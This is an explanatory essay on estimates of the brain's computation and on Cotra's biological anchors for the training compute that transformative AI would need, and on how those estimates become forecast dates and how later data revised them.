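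Christiano roughly estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100 GPU, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared spikes crossing synapses to the steps a supercomputer takes when it searches a network, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. The eight supercomputers it looked at performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. At that ratio, the brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at least 100 times Christiano's estimate. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate.

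### What the four methods add up to

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹, depending on the type of arithmetic |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less (Christiano), or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ (AI Impacts) |

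From these estimates, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. The first conclusion is consistent with almost a 50% chance that 10¹⁵ is too little, so that figure is a best guess rather than a cautious upper bound. A forecaster who wants a cautious bound would use 10²¹, which is a million times higher.

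Both statements are about how much computing power is enough, because it is much harder to show that less would fail. Someone could show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough by describing one program that would work with that much, but to show that it is necessary, they would have to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists can do this for a few simple problems, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, but not for writing a scientific paper.

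Even so, nobody has proved that 10¹⁵ is enough, because nobody has run a model of a whole brain at this level of detail and watched it perform human tasks. With so little direct evidence, experts looking at the same findings can reach very different figures, depending on where they start. Some start with simple models that have had some success and add detail only when they see a strong reason to, while others start with everything biologists have found in a neuron and need a strong reason to leave anything out.

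### Could a machine manage with much less?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has three main reasons for being confident that a better-designed program could use fewer FLOP than the brain to do what people do.

His first reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so when a person recognises something in a fraction of a second, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. It makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't possible when each step depends on the result of the one before.

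A machine with time for only a few sequential steps can need more computation to get the same answer. For example, a computer can find one word among 100,000 in an alphabetical dictionary by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the word, and repeating this about 17 times. A machine with time for only one step would have to compare the word with all 100,000 entries at once, which is about 6,000 times as much work.

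Second, neurons are noisy, so the brain needs spare copies that a computer wouldn't. A transistor circuit can add two numbers exactly, while a brain needs many unreliable synapses to do so. Markus Meister, an expert Carlsmith consulted, thought that the brain represents a single quantity with huge numbers of neurons because one neuron probably can't do it reliably.

The third reason is energy. After each spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of charged particles back across each stretch of its membrane. Yudkowsky estimates that this takes about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Carlsmith cites a consistent 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues of 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum for cells and synapses. Neurons are much older than human intelligence, and Yudkowsky argues that if evolution still hasn't made them efficient, it is very unlikely to have perfected the newer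 "software" that runs on them.

Jacob Cannell argues instead that the brain is near its physical limits. One point in his favor is that Landauer's minimum covers only erasing a bit. A brain also has to send signals over several centimetres and make them strong enough to stand out from the noise. Any physical device would need extra energy for this, so some of the factor of half a million is unavoidable. Biology can also come close to the minimum in some cases. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells assembling proteins use only about ten times the Landauer minimum per operation, far less than the best supercomputers use.

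Yudkowsky and Cannell could both be largely right, because energy efficiency and algorithmic efficiency are different. Energy efficiency is how many useful operations a system gets from each joule, while algorithmic efficiency is how few operations it needs to complete a task. A brain that gets as many operations as physically possible from 20 watts could still use more of them than a task requires.

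Only algorithmic efficiency affects how many FLOP/s a machine needs. If Cannell is right, engineers may struggle to build a computer that does the brain's work on 20 watts, but the computer won't need more FLOP/s. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million therefore doesn't mean a machine could use half a million times fewer FLOP. It supports his conclusion only indirectly, by suggesting that evolution leaves a lot of waste in place. His arguments about speed and noise are more relevant, because they concern extra operations that a computer could avoid. They make it very likely that the brain uses more FLOP/s than the minimum, but he doesn't use them to estimate how many more.

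The gap between the computing power the brain uses and what a machine would need probably varies a great deal between tasks. If the brain's computing power is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head uses 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while a computer needs a single multiplication. On the other hand, Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to perform at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, but a machine would need nearly as much computing power as the brain for any such task.

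## Adding the cost of learning and of evolution

Training a program takes far more compute than running it. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one minute of thought takes 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives six estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), and even the lowest is more than a hundred billion times that amount.

Her six biological anchors differ mainly in how much of human evolution and learning developers would have to repeat. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a critique of her report, explains the two extremes. Someone who counts only one lifetime assumes that a newborn brain contains very little intelligence and that nearly all of it comes from learning, while someone who counts all of evolution assumes that most of the work went into producing the newborn brain.

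Cotra assumed throughout that developers would use the kinds of network and training methods available in 2020. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, that her estimates were "very much in flux".

### One lifetime of learning

Cotra allowed about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a baby to grow into an adult at the peak of their productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

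This lifetime estimate is surprisingly small. By 2019 DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million. A large company could easily have afforded ten times as much.

But AI methods in 2020 learned far less efficiently than a brain. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model, on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Its program for the video game Dota 2 had played for about 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, for about 10,000. None was close to transformative. Developers would also have to build in whatever babies know from birth, such as a rough sense of faces, or make up for it with extra training. Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime estimate by about 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She called this choice somewhat arbitrary and gave substantial probability to much higher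 figures.

She then raised the estimate again, reasoning that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money from a weaker one. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of figures between 10²³ and 10²⁷, especially at the low end. This removed about 30% of the probability in her original distribution and left a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP.

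Her argument works well for methods that companies already knew about, and later systems have supported it at the low end. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-4. That is about 20 times the lifetime estimate, and GPT-4 still fell far short of people at many tasks. But the argument provides little evidence about methods nobody has discovered, because no company could have paid to use them.

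### Comparing machines with organs

Cotra also used evidence from outside computing. Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost. Cotra thought running a brain was more like running an organ, and a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing one. This is partly why she multiplied the lifetime estimate by 1,000 but the brain's running compute by only 10. The latter gave 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a transformative model.

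David Schneider-Joseph objected to these comparisons in a 2026 comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He describes Cotra's allowance as about 2.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 300), give or take one. It came from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and from the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. He points out that most of this had little to do with how good machine learning was in 2020, and that the same comparisons would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later.

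Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had made these comparisons and concluded that transformative AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with the methods of the day. If better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, it falls to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2020. But a forecaster who makes the same comparisons in 2020 starts again at 10²⁸ FLOP, which ignores twenty years of better methods. The two figures for 2020 differ by a factor of about 250, nearly as large as the whole allowance.

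Schneider-Joseph seems to be right about the organs and leaves. In an earlier discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter noted that typical solar panels capture 15 to 20% of the energy in sunlight, so they can't become ten times better. Progress in AI won't change how solar panels compare with leaves. But Cotra also considered how much experience GPT-3 and AlphaStar had needed, which does depend on the AI methods of the time. Schneider-Joseph's objection is a good reason to trust the factor of 1,000 less, but not to drop it.

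### Training a network as large as a brain

Epoch AI reports that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She gave 65% to three neural network anchors, in which the brain determines only the size of the network. She estimated how much training such a network would need from the way existing networks behave as they get larger:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the compute the network uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second. Cotra used 10¹⁶ FLOP for F.

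P is the number of parameters. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra thought it would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep up with a person, since people read about four words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so a network that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is similar to the number of synapses in the brain.

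K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples. A larger network needs more of them because training has to set more parameters. In one example, Cotra used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. With these values, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples.

H, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. It determines how long each example has to be. If the network predicts the next word, developers can tell immediately. A network that learns to handle customer service calls might need a few minutes per example, though Cotra expected less, because much of what it has to learn is ordinary grammar. If the network learns to write novels or prove theorems, developers might have to wait for the finished work.

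Cotra considered three ranges of horizon length. In this table, the fourth column comes from multiplying the single values above:

| Anchor | Range of horizon lengths | Middle value | FLOP from single values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

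Her medians are lower than the single-value figures by a factor of 2 to 20. She combined probability distributions for the size of the network, the amount of data it needs and the horizon length, instead of multiplying one value for each. Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different medians for two of the anchors, 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one.

### How long should each example be?

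Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from how people learn. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does, for example when starting an unfamiliar job. The standard training method, gradient descent, is far less efficient, and she doubted that researchers could design a replacement by hand. Instead, they might use gradient descent to train a network that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

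Evolution seems to have done something similar. It selected animals that learned well, and testing a change to the brain took about a generation. Over the relevant period, a generation probably lasted several months or years. Cotra thought that, without better evidence, we should expect developers to need examples of similar length.

She tested this idea on video games. A person takes a few hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so she assumed a horizon length of one hour. She also assumed a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training it to learn new games as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had trained a network to do this by then, and the cost would explain why. But this is only weak evidence for the idea, because the method might not have worked however much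 was spent.

Developers may be able to avoid long examples. People who understand a task can judge an AI's work early, just as a teacher can tell whether homework was good for a child without waiting twenty years. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it combine many of them. Some skills carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do from small numbers to large ones. And a task may include only a few simple skills that take a long time to judge. For instance, a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played very well with a horizon length of about 2 minutes, because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy hardly mattered.

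A realistic training run would probably mix examples of many lengths. Cotra considered one simple model in which a fraction q of the examples are one second long, the same fraction of the remainder are ten seconds long, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it lasts 4.4 years, so the training compute is about 150,000 times higher. Nobody knew the right value of q, or whether this was the right model.

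More recently, Alexander tried to narrow the range in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but they weren't transformative, so he ruled out a horizon of seconds. He also doubted that a horizon of years was necessary, because people can split most long projects into parts that take less than a year.

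This reasoning mixes up two quantities. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length concerns the experience needed to train it. A network trained on short examples could still learn to complete long tasks, so METR's results can't rule out the short-horizon anchor on their own. Alexander also notes, more usefully, that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's overall forecast, because the anchors above and below it roughly cancel out.

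### Using the genome as a shortcut

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, roughly as much as one CD. Evolution only had to search for a short set of instructions that builds a brain. The brain then sets its own 10¹⁴ or more synapses by learning.

In the genome anchor, Cotra supposed that developers could do the same. Their network would still run on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but training would have to set only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the genome and 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network anchors. She assumed that each example would last between 1 and 32 years, since natural selection acts on how whole lives turn out. Her median estimate of the training compute was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far below the long-horizon anchor, because the network needs far fewer examples.

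She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. It would have to perform millions of operations with each parameter at every step, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. If this were easy, researchers would probably have done it already to save money. They might have to understand how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good, and even then gradient descent might not work on the network.

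Cotra found another interpretation more plausible, in which developers might train an ordinary large network mostly on short examples, and the size of the genome would indicate how many long ones they had to add. But mice have about as much DNA as people do. If the genome were a good guide to the cost of training, teaching a mouse-sized network to learn new video games would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, and researchers had tried meta-learning without achieving this. She considered this substantial evidence against the genome anchor, which she gave a weight of 10%.

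### Counting all of evolution

For her highest anchor, Cotra assumed that developers would have to match the computation of every nervous system in the history of animals. She calculated it as follows:

1. The first nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago. To the nearest order of magnitude, this is 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Most animals with neurons have been tiny. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive at any time, and she used 10²¹.
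3. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed that each worm performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together, the worms perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
4. Multiplying 10²⁵ FLOP/s by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The seven billion people alive when Cotra was writing performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes. She left people out because the human population was far smaller for nearly all our history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

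At this rate, the world's nervous systems perform as much computation in two seconds as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take such large numbers seriously when AI has achieved so much with so little computation. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will need 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether that amount would be enough.

### Could it take more than evolution did?

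Cotra estimated the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, but counted only what happened inside nervous systems. Natural selection also depended on bodies, food, predators, weather and other animals. A developer who wanted to rerun evolution on a computer would have to simulate at least some of these, which would take more computation than Cotra counted.

How much this adds depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulation has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt review several estimates of the added computation. Nuño Sempere suggested using existing simulations as guides, such as the video game Minecraft, whose recommended hardware performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere, which ran on about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running either one for all of evolutionary time would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

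That figure is for a single world, which 10²¹ worms would have to share. If each worm needed its own copy of a world as complex as Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and simulating the environments would take far more computation than simulating the brains.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and counts atoms. Counting only neurons is arbitrary, because evolution changes DNA and selects for survival and reproduction, which can depend as much on an animal's heart or gut as on its brain. The critique allows 10²⁸ atoms for each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The critique gives 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.) Actually simulating the molecules may take far more, because every atom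 affects the others around it.

Developers would not need to copy evolution atom by atom, though the point about DNA is a good one. They want a process that selects for intelligence, and most of the chemistry in a worm's gut is irrelevant to that.

Erdil instead tried to limit the total using physics. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. He combined this with Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, made large reductions for waste, and arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy that people use per FLOP. Their upper bounds were about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the whole body's energy use and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the brain's. But a brain running at 20 watts and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, and at that rate a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's much lower results must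 depend on further assumptions, so they are a weak reason to lower Cotra's figure.

### Was evolution lucky?

Any beings who ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves almost nowhere else. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in 2012, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* If only one in a million Earth-like planets produced intelligent life, a developer who reran evolution might need about a million attempts, which would take around 10⁴⁷ FLOP in total instead of 10⁴¹.

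A million is also roughly the largest correction that Erdil thought likely. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that he used a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life depends on about six "hard steps", each very unlikely in the time available. On the few planets where they all happen, they tend to be spread evenly over the planet's history. On Earth, the last one would have been around 300 million years ago. But Erdil also argued that the abilities most relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. If so, they were probably not hard steps, and the estimate needs no correction.

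Cotra mentions that crows and octopuses can both learn skills their ancestors never needed. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, so flexible learning probably evolved at least twice. This makes it less likely that learning was a fluke, but it provides little evidence about language or science, which only people have.

The selection effect doesn't apply to the lifetime estimate, because billions of children have learned to speak and reason, too many for luck to explain their success.

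### Can developers search better than evolution?

The main reason to think 10⁴¹ FLOP is more than enough is that evolution is a very inefficient search. Genes mutate at random, and the only feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which often depends on luck. Gradient descent computes which way to adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. Developers can also use smaller populations, measure success more accurately and skip long periods when nothing relevant to intelligence changed. Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thought this was a good enough reason to cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%.

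Cotra agreed that developers could probably improve on evolution, but she didn't lower the median, to roughly compensate for computation she might have missed, such as any that took place before true neurons evolved.

On the other side, Jennifer Lin argued that evolution searched a much wider range of designs than AI researchers do. A brain can change its structure during life, for example, while most artificial networks have a fixed structure. If intelligence depends on a design outside the range researchers search, more compute won't help them find it. Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't quantify this objection or Hobbhahn's, although these may matter more than the ones they could.

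Cotra put the probability that transformative AI would need more compute than the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP at about 10%, which makes the anchor a soft upper bound. That seems a fair judgement if developers train networks roughly as they do now, because they don't have to simulate a planet. The estimate would be too low for someone who planned to rerun evolution.

### A brain-like way of learning

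Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the high anchors are much too high. In a 2021 post about the lifetime anchor, and again in 2025, he argued that a learning algorithm like the brain's would need little compute. If he is right, training could take close to the lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cotra's larger figures mostly reflect how inefficient the methods of 2020 were.

Cotra considered two ways the lifetime anchor might turn out to be correct. First, a network far smaller than the brain might be enough, provided it could learn from examples of a few seconds each. She thought this unlikely, because such a network would have to be much more efficient than anything evolution has produced. Second, researchers might get a brain-sized network to learn from far less data, but she saw no plausible way to do that within two to five years.

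A brain-like learning algorithm would do that. Her doubts are about what researchers could achieve soon after 2020, so they aren't reasons to doubt that someone could find such an algorithm later.

The size of the genome also supports Byrnes to some extent. Everything that evolution passes on to a child has to fit into 750 megabytes, including the instructions for building the whole body. A newborn therefore can't start with much detailed knowledge, and most of what an adult knows must come from learning.

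But a short program can still be extremely hard to find, and the lifetime estimate leaves out the search for it. Byrnes's view therefore lowers the estimate of how much compute AI needs, but doesn't help predict when anyone will discover how to use that compute. Cotra's higher anchors remain useful as estimates of how much compute might be needed to succeed without that discovery.

| Anchor | Derivation | Cotra's median FLOP | What it would take to exceed it |
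|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds gives 10²⁴, which she raised because known methods learn less efficiently | 10²⁸ | Training methods more than 10,000 times less efficient than a child's learning |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | Essential skills that developers can't judge within minutes |
| Genome | Brain-sized running compute, 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, examples of about 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | No network as compact as the genome that developers can find and train |
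| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | Essential skills that take months or years to judge |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 1 year | 10³⁸ | A network much larger than the brain, or a need for data that grows faster than in existing networks |
| Evolution | 10²¹ nematodes at 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | Very detailed simulated environments, an unusually lucky evolution on Earth, or a search less efficient than natural selection |

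## Turning a compute figure into a date

A forecaster who has estimated the training compute for human-level AI can turn it into a date by asking how far today's largest training run falls short and how quickly developers are closing the gap. Suppose the largest run today uses C FLOP and effective compute grows g-fold each year. After t years, the largest run will be worth C × gᵗ FLOP at today's level of efficiency. If AI needs R FLOP at the same level of efficiency, developers get there when:

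t = log₁₀(R / C) / log₁₀(g)

The number of years needed is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude developers cover each year. Suppose the gap is ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers cover 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and need 18 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they cover 1.03 and need 9.7 years.

Large errors in R therefore change the date relatively little. If AI needs ten times as much compute as the forecaster thought, the date is 1.8 years later at the slower rate and one year later at the faster rate. An error in g is more serious because it affects every year of the forecast.

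Four things multiply together to give g:

g = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in run length × algorithmic progress

Spending here means money a developer puts into chips and data centers. Run length counts separately because running the same chips for twice as long yields twice as many FLOP.

Cotra's 2020 forecast illustrates the calculation. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, one dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. A run of 10³³ FLOP, near the middle of her estimates, would have cost $10¹⁶, or about a hundred times the world's annual output. But she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the FLOP required every two to three years. By 2040 each would have halved about eight times, cutting the cost by a factor of 2¹⁶, to roughly $150 billion. She also expected developers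 to spend $1 billion on the largest run in 2025 and to double that every two years, reaching between $100 billion and $200 billion in 2040. The 10³³ FLOP run would therefore become affordable in about 2040.

Her overall forecast was later, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She put a quarter of her weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which need far more than 10³³ FLOP. She also assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of a country's GDP on one training run, and that algorithms could improve by only two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

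Alexander changed her assumptions. He gave the anchors different weights, cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift made the forecast look less sensitive to its assumptions than it was, because some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later.

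### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec's 1988 forecast did not account for training. He put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Yudkowsky dates that hardware to 2008, which looks too late because Japan's Earth Simulator ran at more than 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002, and the fastest supercomputer had reached 10¹⁵ by 2008. The hardware therefore probably arrived several years before Moravec expected, but human-level AI still didn't follow.

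An error in Moravec's figure for the brain can't explain why his forecast failed. In Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Moravec points out that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in place of 10¹³, the forecast would still have failed by 2008.

The omission of training compute explains much more. A computer just fast enough to run a brain in real time would need 30 years to get through 30 years of learning, even if it learned as efficiently as a child. With the methods Cotra had in mind, it would need far longer. A machine with Moravec's 10¹³ FLOP/s would take about three trillion years to complete a training run of 10³³ FLOP.

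Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly researchers learn about algorithms, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two factors.

Alexander illustrates the danger with a Victorian scientist forecasting when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon already does, and estimates that it is about 350,000 metres across, a tenth of its real size. The largest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. Reaching 350,000 metres would take 10.8 more doublings, so the scientist predicts space travel in 2052. The arithmetic is correct, but the method is wrong because a ship's length doesn't determine whether it can reach space.

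For compute to be a better choice than ship length, adding more of it has to bring AI closer to human performance. Karnofsky makes this point about electricity in a reply to Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power, if AI had begun to do things that insects can do using roughly as much power as an insect does, and if no better measure were available. He thinks compute comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This is a good answer to the ship example, but it supports only the claim that more compute helps, not any particular value of R.

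Later forecasts based on the brain's running compute gave later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1999 Moravec moved his forecast to 2040, and that in about 2000 Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Alexander gives 2023 for Kurzweil, but is probably referring to a different prediction. Kurzweil estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 of hardware to match it in around 2023, but he didn't expect a machine to pass for a person in conversation until 2029.

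Yudkowsky suspected that such dates reflect the forecasters more than they reflect AI. He cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Moravec's first forecast was 22 years ahead and Cotra's median was 32. The researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of published forecasts, excluding those for dates after 2100, and the median was 25 years ahead. The pattern has since weakened. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most dates in the debate by 2026 fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

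### Why Cotra's median looks too late

In 2022, two years after her report, Cotra moved her median to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traces most of the problem to g. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compares forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year.

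Both forecast spending and the price of compute well, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. They left out run length, which also grew. Their biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they actually became 3.0 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, this parameter accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in g.

The table shows when compute would reach Cotra's median for each anchor at each growth rate, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The dates assume that growth never slows, so they aren't her own forecasts.

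| Anchor | Cotra's median FLOP | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, but at the faster rate their dates are only 12 years apart. For the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra gave the most weight, changing g brings the date forward by about ten years. The lifetime anchor's date has already passed without transformative AI, which is some evidence that 10²⁸ FLOP was too low.

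Davidson's model is more complicated because g isn't constant. His report for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Between those points, AI does a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 as the model's original date for human-level AI, while Alexander gives 2043.

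Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. The model's original settings gave 2040, and faster growth explains only part of the difference. Crox raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, which moved the date to late 2034. He also cut the training compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured at 2022 levels of efficiency. He chose the lower figure because he estimated that the AI models of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he admitted this was hard to establish. For someone who accepts the new growth rates but not this estimate, the model gives a date in the mid-2030s.

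Alexander considers the corrected date a success because it agrees with what forecasters now think. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly calls the record of brain-based forecasts "surprisingly good", since Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have held up better than most of what their contemporaries would have said. Both judgements compare old forecasts with current ones. A brain-based forecaster with the right growth rates would have reached today's view early, but that view could be wrong. Only brain-based dates that have already passed, such as Moravec's 2010, can be checked against events.

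Cotra's probabilities were also too confident. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Hobbhahn, whose critique Alexander quotes, blamed this on her using single fixed values for the rate at which compute gets cheaper and the rate at which algorithms improve. He thought she should have used probability distributions that could change over time. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that annual growth of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold are equally likely. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the forecast should be an even chance of about 10 or 18 years. Someone who uses only the slower rate will treat 10 years as practically impossible.

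### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the best of 2012. The most recent, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

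She then chose a slower rate for transformative AI. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on image classification, which has a simple, well-defined test, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The adjustment made her forecast worse, though her reasons were sensible. It accounts for about a third of the difference between her 1.3 and the 3.0 that Epoch AI found. The rest arose because the rate for image classification was already slower than Epoch AI's.

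Alexander attributes this to algorithms improving at very different rates on easy and hard tasks. By 2012 researchers could already match AlexNet, so they had less room to reduce the compute this took than they had at the frontier of AI.

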